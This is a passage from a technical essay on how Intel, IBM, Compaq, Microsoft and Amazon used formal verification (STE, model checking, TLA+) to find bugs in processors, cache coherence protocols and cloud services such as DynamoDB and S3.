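The cut follows the way the hardware works, which resembles long multiplication on paper. To compute *A* × *B* + *C*, the circuit splits *B* into small digits *bₙ*, multiplies *A* by each digit, shifts the resulting partial products into place and adds them up. O'Leary's outline of the proof has four facts:

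1. The digits represent *B*, so *B* = Σ *bₙ* · 2ᵏⁿ.
2. Each partial product *Pₙ* equals *A* · *bₙ*.
3. The adder network computes *P* = Σ *Pₙ* · 2ᵏⁿ.
4. The final adder computes *R* = *P* + *C*.

Substituting the second and third facts into the fourth gives *R* = Σ *A* · *bₙ* · 2ᵏⁿ + *C*. Taking *A* out of the sum and using the first fact gives *R* = *A* · *B* + *C*. STE checks what the circuit does to strings of bits. The theorem prover relates those strings to whole numbers and checks the algebra, so the engineers would notice any gap between the parts of the proof.

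Kaivola and Narasimhan verified the Pentium 4's multiplier in this way. First they used STE to check each partial product against the two inputs. Then they disconnected the circuit at the partial products, treated these as free inputs, and checked everything from there to the rounded result. Free inputs can take combinations of values that the first half of the multiplier never produces, so the engineers also had to establish limits on them. The second check covered the rounding logic, including the sticky bit, so it would fail on a fault like the one in FMUL.

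The proofs took a lot of work to set up but were useful again on later chips. Schubert reports that engineers could build new proofs in less than half the original time. When they reran the old proofs on the first new version of the Pentium 4, they found another complex floating-point bug.

### Model checking and the 21-cycle deadlock

Intel used model checking proper for most of the Pentium 4 outside the floating-point units. According to Schubert, the engineers had one tool for properties in temporal logic and another for bounded model checking. They used the bounded tool first because its quick counterexamples helped them correct their specifications before attempting a full proof.

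Schubert lists five of the critical bugs. Two are the adder and multiplier bugs that Bentley describes. The other three were in control logic, and the model checkers probably found them. The circuit that measures instruction length gave a wrong length for an illegal instruction at one particular alignment. The microinstruction sequencer could continue from the wrong place after the processor mispredicted a branch. The trace cache, which stores decoded instructions, could drop valid data and leave the processor stuck.

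Schubert also describes a deadlock that took 21 cycles to develop and involved more than one cluster. Several designers had written the logic, each for their own area, and their units depended on one another's resources in ways that could permanently halt the processor. It would have been nearly impossible for them to consider every 21-cycle sequence. Simulating 21 cycles of the whole chip takes only a few seconds, but there are far too many sequences to try. If ten independent yes-or-no events can happen in each cycle, there are 2²¹⁰ (about 10⁶³) possible sequences. Like the lost update in the counter program, the deadlock depended on the order of events.

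These model checkers could handle only a few hundred inputs and state elements at once, so the engineers had to split each property into simpler ones, prove those separately, and keep track of every assumption about the rest of the chip that each proof relied on. Changes to the design often broke this set of proofs and assumptions. The engineers spent about three person-years verifying one property, that the memory execution unit clears instructions from a set of registers when their execution should stop.

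Intel later extended STE to properties with no time limit. In this method, generalized STE, the user draws a graph, which can contain loops, and labels each edge with a stimulus and an expected response. Generalized STE reduced the work on the memory property to five person-quarters for one later version of the chip and one and a half for the next. It also led to a proof that the scheduler always picked the oldest ready instruction. The original proof, in hundreds of parts, had shown only that the scheduler would pick one of the ready instructions if there were any.

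By 2003 Intel had found no design errors in the parts of the Pentium 4 that it had formally verified.

### Replacing tests on the Core i7

Up to this point, Intel had used formal verification in addition to a full programme of tests. Kaivola and colleagues explain that this made formal verification hard to justify, because thorough testing finds most of the bugs and gets most of the credit. The remaining bugs are in obscure parts of the design, so a small amount of formal work finds nothing new and a large amount finds only a few.

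A partial proof also did not save much testing. Intel's main method was coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list every interesting situation they can think of and run partly random tests until they have hit most of them. They hope the tests will also hit situations nobody listed. If the engineers skipped the situations a proof already covered, they would lose this chance to hit unlisted situations in the rest of the design.

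For the Core i7, launched in 2008, Intel dropped coverage-driven testing entirely for the execution cluster, the part of the processor that computes the results of more than 2,700 kinds of microinstruction. Microinstructions are the simple steps into which the processor breaks its instructions. On the previous design, the Core 2, Intel had extended its proofs from floating-point arithmetic to almost all of the cluster's data-processing circuits and had begun to reduce testing there.

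Five to eight people worked on the Core i7 proofs at any one time, for a total of about twenty person-years. The effort was comparable to that of a normal testing team for one cluster, perhaps slightly larger. The team still used simulation to get the early design working and to run some stress tests, and another team tested the whole chip. Because designers were constantly changing the code, the proof team reran a selection of the proofs every night and all of them every week.

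For each microinstruction, and each port through which it could enter the cluster, the engineers proved a statement of this form:

assumptions ⇒ result = specification(source data).

Intel's engineers could verify most microinstructions with a single direct symbolic simulation, but they had to split addition into cases, and multiplication and division into stages.

Some of the assumptions concerned the cluster's internal state. STE starts from an arbitrary state, including ones the real circuit can never reach, and a correct design can fail from those. The engineers therefore wrote an invariant describing the states the circuit can be in. They proved that it holds after the chip starts up and that every step preserves it, so they could rely on it in the other proofs. The invariant had about 800 parts, mainly because the chip saves power by stopping the clock in idle circuits, which meant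 that simple facts about what a signal must contain no longer held automatically.

Other assumptions concerned what the neighbouring clusters would send. A proof that assumes a certain combination of signals never arrives is of little use if the rest of the chip does send it. Intel's tools translated every such assumption into a small checking program, which ran alongside the ordinary simulations of the whole chip and raised an alarm if the assumption failed. These alarms led the engineers to correct many assumptions. The simulations covered only a small fraction of what the chip can do, so they could not prove an assumption true, but checking assumptions this way took little extra effort because Intel was already running the simulations.

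### Bugs that reached the Core i7's silicon

Three bugs in the execution cluster got into the first chips, and Intel had to fix them before the design was ready for production.

The first involved a shortcut that passes the result of one operation straight to another. When a 64-bit integer result went directly to a floating-point store and its bits matched the pattern for negative infinity, the chip signalled an event incorrectly. The engineers had verified the store operation, but the faulty circuit met their specification because it treated this event as a "don't care", meaning either behaviour was acceptable.

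The second bug was a collision between the core's two threads. Each thread has a bit that records whether it is running in 64-bit mode. If both threads broadcast this bit at the same time, the chip could store one thread's value for both. The engineers had planned to verify this logic but had not done so before tape-out.

The third bug caused the chip to report a general protection fault instead of the correct stack fault when certain memory reads crossed the boundary of the valid address range. The execution cluster correctly followed the protocol it shared with the memory cluster, but the protocol was wrong. A proof about one cluster could show that it followed the protocol, but not that the two clusters together did what a programmer would expect.

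Tests of the whole chip caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. In one, certain reads from a table of constants corrupted the result of a later comparison. Again, the engineers had not yet finished the relevant proof. In the other, the chip flagged an exact result as inexact. The proof had succeeded because the circuit matched its specification, but both came from an earlier project and lacked a change that Intel had intended to make.

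Three of the five misses came from faulty specifications and two from unfinished work. Kaivola and colleagues conclude that none resulted from a failure of their methodology. That is generous, since writing the specifications was a large part of the method. They do say that automatically comparing the specifications with the model used in ordinary simulation would probably have caught at least two of the three.

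The execution cluster had fewer bugs in its first silicon than any other cluster on the chip. This is good evidence that the proofs were at least an adequate substitute for the tests they replaced, but weaker evidence that they were better, because the clusters differ in difficulty. Bentley found that the memory cluster produced the most hardware bugs on both the Pentium Pro and the Pentium 4, around a quarter of the total on each. Arithmetic also has unusually clear specifications, and Intel's team had a decade of accumulated proofs and experience.

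### IBM's experience

IBM relied more on model checking and, as of 2006, made little use of theorem provers. On one processor project it applied formal verification to about 40 components, including parts of the instruction unit, the floating-point unit, the memory subsystem and the input/output chips. Its engineers found more than 200 design flaws and estimated that simulation would have missed 15% of them, or about 30. Some had already gone undetected through one or two years of simulation.

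These figures appear on a teaching slide and almost certainly describe the POWER4, which IBM introduced in 2001. They refer to "functional formal verification", IBM's name for this work. Paruthi says in *Large-scale Application of Formal Verification* that IBM first tried it as an experiment on the POWER3 and then made a larger, more defined effort on the POWER4. The number of components on the slide fits the POWER4 effort much better than the POWER3 experiment.

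Intel estimated that testing would have missed about 20 of the just over 100 bugs that formal verification found in the Pentium 4. Both companies therefore put the share that testing would have missed at between a seventh and a fifth. These estimates rest on engineers' opinions about what tests would have caught, so their agreement should not carry too much weight.

The POWER4 had 174 million transistors and 1.5 million lines of code. *Integrating FV Into Main-Stream Verification* (Baumgartner, 2006) reports that no verification technique had come close to handling a whole POWER processor. Searches based on binary decision diagrams tended to run out of memory above a few hundred state variables. IBM therefore chose the components that were most complex or hardest to test for formal verification. It also used a hybrid method, in which ordinary simulation drives the design into an unusual state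 and a formal search then explores everything that can happen in the next few steps. This method reaches deep bugs that neither simulation nor formal search would be likely to find alone, but it cannot prove that none remain.

On the POWER7, IBM put the teams that tested each unit in charge of its formal verification too, and found hundreds of bugs. IBM also used model checking after the chips were made. A failure on the test floor may require many events to coincide, and is hard to reproduce in a simulation of the whole system. Once engineers had narrowed the fault down to one block, they could use a model checker to find a sequence of inputs that caused it. They then reran the checker on the corrected block to confirm that the fault was gone.

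### Later work at Intel

According to O'Leary, by 2016 Intel was applying its arithmetic proofs to nearly all of its processor and graphics designs. It also used bounded model checking to look for bugs in other RTL code, and TLA+ and similar tools for protocols such as cache coherence. The specifications and scripts for the arithmetic work exceeded a million lines. Many of the proofs were derived from those for the Pentium 4. O'Leary considered the effort of verifying a design less important than the effort of reverifying it after each change.

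Other parts of a chip were harder to verify because engineers can state exactly what multiplication should do, but they usually describe the rest of a design in English, tables and diagrams. They also have to model the surroundings of whatever they verify, and O'Leary says this effort limits the use of formal methods.

Bar Kama and Kaivola later applied Intel's proofs to security. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which became public in 2018, had shown that a program could infer secret data from the effects of operations whose results the processor had already discarded. Intel's engineers wanted to know whether an operation in the execution cluster could output data left behind by an earlier one. By then the cluster had more than 5,000 kinds of micro-operation.

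The engineers required the result of an operation to depend only on that operation's own source data. They could check this property without a complete specification of what the operation should compute. STE makes the check fairly easy because every symbol's name identifies the signal and the moment it came from. If the formula for a result contains a symbol from outside the operation's source data, the result depends on data it should not.

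This mattered because the existing specifications left some results undefined. For example, a floating-point operation may leave rare inputs to microcode, in which case its own output doesn't affect the answer. Designers use this freedom to simplify circuits. But in a circuit whose clock stops to save power, old data can remain until the next operation arrives, and an undefined output may pass it on. The engineers found several previously unknown leaks of this kind. All were local to the cluster, and a local leak does not by itself let an attacker read the data. As with the negative-infinity bug on the Core i7, the earlier proofs had passed despite this behaviour because the specification didn't cover it.

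## Cache coherence protocols at Compaq, Intel and Microsoft

In a computer with several processors, each processor keeps copies of recently used values in a cache, a small, fast memory of its own, because fetching values from main memory is slow. Several caches may hold copies of the same memory location, and when one processor changes its copy, the others are out of date. A cache coherence protocol is the set of rules and messages by which the hardware prevents processors from using outdated copies.

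Even a program that uses locks correctly depends on this protocol. A lock is a value in memory, so if two processors have conflicting copies of it, both can take the lock at once. The shared counter from the first example could then lose updates even though a lock guards it.

### A protocol with three states

In a simple protocol, each processor's copy of a memory location is in one of three states. *Invalid* means the processor has no usable copy. *Shared* means it may read the copy but not change it. *Modified* means it may do both, and the copy may be newer than the value in main memory. A controller called the directory tracks which processors have copies. To write, a processor sends a request to the directory, which instructs every other processor with a copy to give it up, waits for their replies, and then grants permission.

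The protocol must maintain this invariant for every memory location and every two different processors *p* and *q*:

state[*p*] = Modified ⇒ state[*q*] = Invalid.

The rules seem to guarantee this, but they fail if one message can overtake another. Suppose processors A and B both want to write to a location and neither has a copy:

| Step | Event | A's copy | B's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asks the directory for permission to write | Invalid | Invalid |
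| 2 | The directory records A as the writer and sends it permission | Invalid | Invalid |
| 3 | B asks the directory for permission to write | Invalid | Invalid |
| 4 | The directory tells A to give up its copy | Invalid | Invalid |
| 5 | This order reaches A before the permission does; A has no copy, so it replies "done" | Invalid | Invalid |
| 6 | The directory records B as the writer and sends it permission | Invalid | Invalid |
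| 7 | B receives its permission | Invalid | Modified |
| 8 | A receives its delayed permission | Modified | Modified |

Both processors can now write. If A writes 5 and B writes 7, each keeps reading its own value, and whichever copy goes back to main memory last overwrites the other.

A's reply in step 5 looks reasonable. Caches often discard Shared copies without telling the directory, so a processor must be able to answer an order about a copy it no longer has. The designer could make A delay its reply until its permission arrives, but would then have to ensure that processors never wait for one another in a circle.

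### Errors in a published standard

McMillan's *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking* calls cache coherence protocols perhaps the earliest commercial application of model checking. In 1992, two years before the Pentium division bug became public, Edmund Clarke and his students at Carnegie Mellon University checked the protocol in Futurebus+, an IEEE standard for connecting processors and memory. The protocol had to work across a hierarchy of buses, the shared connections that carry messages. It also allowed a request and its answer to travel separately, so other messages could come between them.

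Clarke's group wrote a precise model of the Futurebus+ protocol for SMV, McMillan's symbolic model checker, and checked it against a formal statement of cache coherence. Clarke (1994), in *Automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, reports several previously undetected errors, apparently the first nontrivial ones that formal methods had found in an IEEE standard. Engineers had been developing the protocol since 1988 and had checked it only by informal means. *A Platform for Combining Deductive with Algorithmic Verification* reports another bug, which Clarke's group had missed, from a later analysis of parts of Futurebus+.

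Also in 1992, David Dill's group at Stanford checked the coherence protocol of another IEEE standard, the Scalable Coherent Interface. Engineers had already discussed the protocol at length, simulated it and even implemented it. The group built its model from the C code that defines the standard and searched only small instances, but still found errors ranging from uninitialized variables to subtle logical mistakes.

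### A proof for one Alpha protocol and a search for the next

The largest early effort with TLA+ concerned the Alpha processors of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), which Compaq later acquired. *TLA+ Verification of Cache-Coherence Protocols* (Akhiani, Doligez and colleagues, 1999) describes two projects. The first, from 1996 to 1997, was on a multiprocessor computer based on the EV6 chip, whose protocol was the most complicated any of the researchers had heard of. A memory barrier instructs a processor to wait until earlier memory requests have a definite order. One of the protocol's optimizations let a processor move past a barrier before the hardware had determined what data those requests would return. Even the designers were surprised that this worked, according to *Checking Cache-Coherence Protocols with TLA+* (Joshi, Lamport and colleagues, 2003).

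No single document described the whole protocol. The researchers worked from an 8 cm pile of about 20 documents, which sometimes used different names for the same object, and from a simulator that one of the designers had written. Three people took three months to write the 1,900-line specification. It covered more than 60 kinds of messages, which they broke down into 15 basic functions.

TLC did not exist yet, so the researchers looked for errors by trying to prove an invariant by hand. They did not have time for a complete proof, so they chose the two parts where they thought an error was most likely. Each part described the sequences of messages that could appear in certain queues. The proof of one part was 2,000 lines long, with cases nested 13 levels deep. They stopped halfway through the other because they no longer expected to find much. The project took more than two person-years.

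The researchers found one error in the protocol, a wrong table entry that simulation had missed. The simplest way to trigger it takes four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages, whereas the failure in the three-state example takes two processors, one location and six messages. The researchers believed that any realistic model containing the error would have too many states for a model checker to search.

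The researchers also found that the protocol allowed a behaviour forbidden by the official Alpha memory model, which defines the values a processor may read. The architects decided that the model was wrong and changed it.

The researchers had expected to find dozens of errors. They attributed the low number to the designers' skill and to their own late start, about two years into the design, when the easy bugs were already gone.

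For the next chip, the EV7, an engineer on Compaq's verification team wrote the specification after about eight hours of instruction in TLA+. The specification was about 1,800 lines long, and TLC could check it without changes. The engineers limited the model to one cache line (the block of memory that a cache copies as a unit), two data values, and two or three processors. That left 6 to 12 million reachable states, and a full search took between three days and a week. Swapping two of the identical processors gives an equivalent state, and 15 extra lines that exploited this symmetry roughly halved the number of states.

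By early 1999, after clearing out the simplest mistakes, the team had found about 66 errors:

| Kind of error | Number |
|---|---|
| Typing errors and other simple slips | 37 |
| Missing cases and conditions that were too strict | 14 |
| Wrong message sent or wrong state set | 11 |
| Other | 4 |

TLC found about 90% of them. Most were mistakes in the specification rather than the chip, often because the English documents were ambiguous.

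Joshi and colleagues' final count was about 70 errors, five of them in the implementation. TLC found one of these five directly. Engineers found the other four by converting TLC's traces into inputs for their RTL simulator, which put the simulator in unusual situations where the RTL violated the protocol. The protocol itself was correct in these four cases, so searching the TLA+ model alone would not have revealed the errors.

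The two projects found few real errors for the work they took. Joshi and colleagues argue that the methods are much more useful early in a design. The designers of the next Alpha chip, the EV8, began writing its official protocol specification in TLA+ before the design was stable. Compaq cancelled that chip, but engineers at Amazon later read the Alpha specifications.

### Checking protocols at Intel before writing RTL

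Several Alpha engineers moved to Intel and continued to use TLA+. One of them, Brannon Batson, describes the design of a new coherence protocol in *High-Level Specifications* (Batson and Lamport, 2003). The engineers spent about two months at a whiteboard and another two writing the specification. While writing it, they kept finding new races and going back to the whiteboard. They then spent a week removing simple mistakes and four weeks finding and fixing bugs with TLC.

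They chose a configuration that TLC could search in about a day and that exercised every action in the specification and every interesting case they knew of. They also occasionally searched larger configurations or ran random simulations of much larger ones.

The engineers then used the model to try out optimizations. They generally considered only those that did not greatly increase the number of reachable states, because those that did made the protocol more complicated. In six weeks, a recent graduate who had just learned TLA+ took one significant optimization from an idea on a whiteboard to a completed check.

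A protocol error is hard to catch later because checking the RTL against the faulty protocol does not reveal it, as happened with the Core i7's memory reads. Electronic Design's *Formal Methodology Validates Cache-Coherence Protocol* points out that the RTL is also too detailed for a search to cover the long sequences of events that produce coherence errors.

*Industrial Use of TLA+* (Lamport, 2019) quotes the results of a later Intel project from Robert Beers's 2008 paper, *Pre-RTL Formal Verification*. A formal verification team checked a new coherence protocol and later compared parts of the RTL with it. Before there was any RTL, the team filed 45 issues, a category the project used for problems that needed special attention. A design lead said the team had "found hundreds of bugs before RTL". Both figures could be right if the team and the designers fixed most bugs without filing an issue,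 but "hundreds" is one person's estimate. The same lead said that this part of the chip had the lowest ratio of bugs to lines of RTL, even though it was new.

By the time Beers wrote, neither the RTL nor the finished chips had shown any bug in the coherence protocol itself. In the areas the team had checked, one bug in the microarchitecture, the processor's internal organization, did reach silicon. According to Beers, the team missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain other protocols inside the chip. If engineers leave an interaction out of the model because they believe it never happens, the model checker cannot reach the states where it causes trouble.

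### The Xbox 360

The late Chuck Thacker, a hardware designer at Microsoft, worked on the memory coherence protocol of the Xbox 360 games console, whose processor came from IBM. In an account that Lamport reproduces, Thacker describes writing a TLA+ model of the protocol with an intern. While doing this, they found a very subtle bug and reported it to IBM.

IBM replied that the bug could not happen. A couple of weeks later it conceded that the bug was real and that its regression tests, which engineers rerun after each change, would not have found it. According to Thacker, without a fix the chips would have deadlocked after about four hours of use, and Microsoft would almost certainly have missed its Christmas launch.

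This is one participant's account, published by the designer of TLA+. Thacker does not say what sequence of events led to the deadlock, where the four-hour figure came from, or whether TLC found the bug or the two of them noticed it while writing the model.

The four-hour figure does make it plausible that simulation would have missed the bug. The console's processor ran at 3.2 GHz, so four hours is about 4.6 × 10¹³ cycles, roughly 190 times as many as Intel simulated on several thousand computers for the whole Pentium 4 before tape-out. Tests on finished chips would have revealed the deadlock within hours, but Microsoft would then have had to wait for new chips.

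In Clarke and Kurshan (1996), *Computer-aided verification*, Masahiro Fujita describes a Fujitsu communications chip that lost and duplicated data several seconds after engineers switched it on. Reproducing the fault in simulation would have taken hundreds of millions of cycles. A Fujitsu engineer first checked the main components separately with SMV and found nothing wrong. He then built a small model of how they were connected, leaving out unrelated hardware and narrowing the data path. In less than half an hour, SMV found a trace of the failure just over 50 cycles long. The real chip took so long to fail because it handled wider and more random data, which rarely produced the coincidence that triggered the fault.

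### Why a few processors are usually enough

Coherence protocols suit model checking partly because engineers can describe them briefly. Even the EV6 protocol, which has 60 kinds of messages, took only 1,900 lines to describe, while the Pentium 4's RTL had more than a million lines. The most important requirement, that a processor with permission to write has the only valid copy, is also much easier to state than the correct behaviour of most other parts of a chip.

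The other reason is that small instances contain most of the interesting situations. Batson and Lamport note that one memory address may be enough if the protocol handles each address independently. Suppose a long trace ends with two processors both able to write to the same address. If the engineer deletes every step that concerns other addresses, the remaining steps still form a possible trace and end in the same violation, so a search with one address would have found it.

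Two data values are often enough because the protocol moves data without examining it. The values only have to show whether a processor has read an old value or a new one.

The argument for modeling only two or three processors is less rigorous, because each processor's messages can affect the others. But many races involve only a few roles, such as one processor holding the copy, one requesting it, and another requesting it at an awkward moment. Additional processors mostly repeat these roles.

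These arguments have exceptions. For example, locations are not independent if messages about them share a queue. The EV6 table error needed two locations and four processors, so the configuration that Compaq later used for the EV7 would have missed it. At least one mistake in the EV7 specification appeared only in configurations too large to search, and a person found it by reading.

Compaq's engineers had more trouble with a protocol for Intel's Itanium processors. Its interesting behavior seemed to require at least four processors, and it relied on other companies' components, which the engineers could model only loosely. Joshi and colleagues report that TLC could not search large enough instances to give adequate confidence, so the engineers used it to run random simulations instead. The largest search that Batson and Lamport knew of covered 900 million states and took about two weeks.

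Engineers also usually left out liveness properties, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", because TLC could check them only on extremely small models. An ordinary search still detects a deadlock of the whole system, because it reaches a state with no possible next step, but it does not detect one processor waiting forever while the others continue.

A proof can remove the limit on the number of processors. McMillan used a proof assistant based on SMV to verify the protocol of Stanford's FLASH multiprocessor for any number of processors.

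Counting the errors found by searching small instances of a protocol cannot establish how many such searches miss. Finished chips are a better test because they run the protocol at full size. The chips from Beers's team at Intel had no coherence protocol bugs. If the team also searched only small instances, this suggests that those searches missed little.

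## TLA+ at Amazon: DynamoDB, S3 and other services

A cloud database, like a cache coherence protocol, must keep several copies of data in agreement. But its copies sit on separate servers that crash, lose disks and drop messages. The Alpha protocols that Compaq's engineers specified in TLA+ did not have to survive such failures. In 2011 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, began using formal methods on systems that had to survive them. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes what they found.

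### How DynamoDB could lose data

AWS launched the database DynamoDB in January 2012. According to *Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022), it divides each table into partitions and keeps three copies of each, called replicas, in different data centres. One replica acts as the leader. When a customer writes a value, the leader records the change in a log and sends the record to the others. Once two of the three replicas have saved it, DynamoDB tells the customer that the write has succeeded. From then on the data is committed, and DynamoDB must never lose it.

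Saving a write on two of the three replicas is enough because any two include at least one that has it. Replacing a failed replica can break this guarantee. Suppose replicas A and B have saved a write and C has not yet received it. A's disk fails, and the group replaces A with an empty replica, D, which copies its data from C. C and D are now two of the three replicas, and neither has the write. If they elect a leader between them, they can continue without the customer's write, even though B still has it. A correct protocol has to prevent this and every longer sequence of crashes, replacements and delayed messages that has the same effect.

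Tim Rath, who created DynamoDB's replication and fault-tolerance mechanisms, tested the code extensively on a simulated network that could lose, duplicate and reorder messages. The team also ran long stress tests on real hardware under many workloads, and held thorough design and code reviews. Rath then wrote detailed informal proofs that the design was correct, and found several bugs in early versions while doing so, before he turned to TLA+.

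### The 35-step bug

Rath learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. To check it, he ran TLC on ten servers, each with eight processor cores and 23 GB of memory. He first checked a small, complicated part of the algorithm, and TLC found no errors.

He then checked the broader fault-tolerant algorithm, and TLC found a bug that could lose data. It required a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps, interleaved with other processing. The shortest trace had 35 high-level steps, though the true minimum may be slightly lower because TLC ran in parallel. Newcombe and colleagues do not publish the trace. TLC later found two serious bugs in other algorithms. Rath fixed all three, and TLC found no errors in the corrected versions.

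Rath wrote in a comment on *Challenges in Designing at Scale*, a blog post by James Hamilton of AWS, that the traces made the bugs easy to understand and that the bugs were easy to fix. He did not think he could have found them just by thinking through the design. He wrote that they could have stayed hidden for years, but that as a system grows, an event that would have taken years to appear can appear within months or days.

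Elhemali and colleagues report that DynamoDB peaked at 89.2 million requests a second in 2021. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-trillion chance per request would happen about every three hours.

### What 35 steps mean for a random test

If a random test has three equally likely choices at each step, the probability that it follows one given 35-step trace is 3⁻³⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. At a million attempts a second, the test would take about 1,600 years on average to follow that trace.

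This calculation overstates how hard the bug was to hit, because many traces may lead to the same bug. Steps on different servers often don't affect one another and can happen in either order. If the 35 steps formed two independent chains of 17 and 18 steps, they could interleave in 35!/(17! × 18!) ways, or about 4.5 billion. The odds would then be about one in 11 million, and a million attempts a second would find the bug in about 11 seconds. A real test of a distributed database is much slower, since it has to start servers, crash them and wait for them to recover. At one attempt a second, the same search would take about four months.

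The DynamoDB bug probably lies between these cases, since it depended on at least part of the order. Crashes are also much rarer in normal operation than one choice in three, so testers inject them.

### Results on other services

Newcombe and colleagues list results for six components. S3 is Amazon's file storage service, and EBS provides virtual disks. The line counts exclude comments.

| System | Component | Specification | Result |
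|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Fault-tolerant network algorithm | 804 lines, PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 lines, PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 lines, TLA+ | 3 bugs, some with 35-step traces |
| EBS | Volume management | 102 lines, PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223 lines, PlusCal | No bugs found; missed a liveness bug |
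| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 lines, TLA+ | 1 bug; verified an aggressive optimization |

Excluding errors in proposed changes, the table lists ten bugs, found with about 3,000 lines of specification. It covers only selected components, so it cannot show how often a specification finds no bugs. One other specification found none but exposed several important ambiguities in an algorithm's documentation.

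The documentation for the S3 network algorithm consisted of many large, complicated diagrams, and the team had been thinking of writing a Java program to try every possible execution. Instead, Fan Zhang wrote two versions of a specification over a couple of weeks. TLC found two subtle bugs, and Zhang verified fixes for both. She then added new features and optimizations to the specification, and TLC quickly showed that some of them would have introduced bugs.

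Another S3 engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, started with an algorithm he knew contained a bug. Several design and code reviews had missed the bug, and it had surfaced only after months of testing. Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing the specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, so he added it to the specification. TLC found a different trace that led to the same problem. The team then proposed a stronger fix, which passed model checking.

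Munteanu knew about the original bug when he wrote the specification, so he could include the parts of the design that mattered. This made finding the bug again a fairly easy test for TLC. The failure of the fix is better evidence, because the reviewers knew exactly what problem they were solving and still missed another way it could occur.

The lock manager's data structure let several threads work on shared data without locks. TLC missed a bug in it because the engineers had not checked liveness. They had checked only whether the design could reach a bad state, as Compaq's engineers did in most of their searches.

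Two engineers, Michael Deardeuff and Chris Newcombe, independently specified one of AWS's most important new algorithms. Their specifications differed a lot in style, but both led to the same critical bug, which makes it less likely that finding it depended on one person's skill or a lucky choice of model.

### Stating what must go right

Engineers normally design for the case where everything works, then ask what might go wrong and protect against the problems they think of. They nearly always stop well before they reach extremely rare combinations of events, because there are too many to imagine. At AWS, the engineers who used TLA+ started instead from what must go right.

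Amazon's engineers first wrote down the properties the system must have, for example that all committed data is present and correct at all times, or that the system eventually answers every request. They then described the design and its environment, including assumptions such as that a process that has not restarted still has the data in its memory, and that a working network connection delivers its messages.

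Finally, they specified what each kind of failure does: network and disk errors, crashes and restarts, the loss and repair of a whole data centre, and actions by human operators. In the model, a crash is one more step that can happen next. TLC tries it wherever the model allows it, including halfway through the recovery from an earlier crash, so the engineer has to think of each kind of failure but not every combination. TLC also ignores probability, so it explores extremely rare events as well as common ones.

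The same search let engineers make changes they would otherwise have considered too risky, such as removing locks or relaxing the order in which messages must arrive. After specifying a replication system that a colleague had designed, Newcombe understood it well enough to propose a change that greatly reduced the time needed to write data. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai give a later example from the Aurora database. Using a model of the protocol for committing transactions, engineers found a way to reduce commits from two network round trips to one and a half without giving up any safety property.

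A specification can be useful even if it uncovers no bugs in the existing design. *Fifteen Years of TLA+* (Brooker, 2024) quotes the developers of one AWS database, who thought precise documentation was perhaps the most useful thing they got from TLA+.

### Most catastrophic failures may be simpler

Amazon's engineers were looking for rare combinations of events, but many serious failures have simple causes. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines 198 randomly selected failures that users reported in five open-source systems for storing and processing data. Of these failures, 90% needed at most three input events, such as starting a service or writing a file, and 98% needed at most three servers. About three quarters always occurred once the right events happened in the right order.

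Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, affecting all or most users. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it wrongly. Often the mistake was trivial. One error handler, which did little more than log a message next to a comment reading "TODO", brought down a production cluster of 4,000 machines. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. With only 48 cases, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, but even the low end, about 44%, is a large share.

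These results suggest that a team that neither tests its error handlers nor uses TLA+ should probably start by testing the error handlers. But the study provides less evidence about Amazon's bugs than it first appears to.

The two counts are not directly comparable, partly because Yuan and colleagues count only input events, while TLC counts every step inside the model. Yuan and colleagues describe a failure in the file system HDFS that takes three inputs: a user uploads a block of data, adds to it, and starts a second storage server. Between these inputs, the central server queues the block for copying, the first storage server gives it a new version number, and the central server later requests the old version. A TLA+ trace would list all of these steps. The 35-step DynamoDB bug may have needed far fewer than 35 input events, though Newcombe and colleagues do not say how many.

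The samples also differ, because the open-source failures had all happened to users, and bugs with simple triggers are more likely to reach users. Amazon's engineers used TLC to find design errors in systems that had already been through fault injection and stress tests, before those errors reached customers. A design error that needs a rare coincidence might never appear in a sample of user reports, yet still destroy data on a service that handles millions of requests a second.

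Formal specification and simple tests also catch different mistakes. An empty error handler is a coding error that a TLA+ model of the design would not contain. The catastrophic failures most like Amazon's are the 34% that involved a situation developers had not foreseen. In one, a computer with faulty memory reported nearly every block it read from HDFS as corrupt. The central server accepted these reports and marked good data as lost for everyone. TLC could have found this flaw only if an engineer had included false reports among the possible failures.

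Yuan and colleagues doubt that model checking would find many of the remaining bugs, because there are too many possible inputs and 38% of the failures occur only in systems that have been running for a long time. This objection applies more to tools that run the real software than to checking a design, because an engineer can shorten the wait in a model, for example by making a table split after two rows instead of millions. Their finding that three servers are almost always enough to reproduce a failure also supports checking small instances.

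### Could other methods have found the bugs?

Rath was convinced that more reviews and testing would not have revealed the 35-step bug. He had good grounds, since he knew the design better than anyone and had already tried reviews, testing and proofs. However, nobody continued the tests to check, and the people making the judgement were also promoting TLA+ within the company. Newcombe and colleagues say only that some of their bugs would have escaped other checks, while Intel's engineers gave a number for theirs.

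*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the version they published in 2015, goes further, stating in its summary that formal methods find design bugs "that cannot be found through any other technique we know of." Munteanu's S3 bug is a counterexample, because months of testing found it. It appears to be the bug in the table's row on redistributing data, so at least one of the ten bugs was probably not new.

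Other systematic searches might also have worked. The Java program that the S3 team considered would have been a model checker for a single algorithm. According to Brooker and Desai, AWS now also widely uses deterministic simulation, which runs the real code in a simulator that controls timing, message order and every other source of randomness. Engineers can then choose unusual orderings or try many of them. Such a tool might have found the DynamoDB bug, though it would have had to run code far more detailed than Rath's model.

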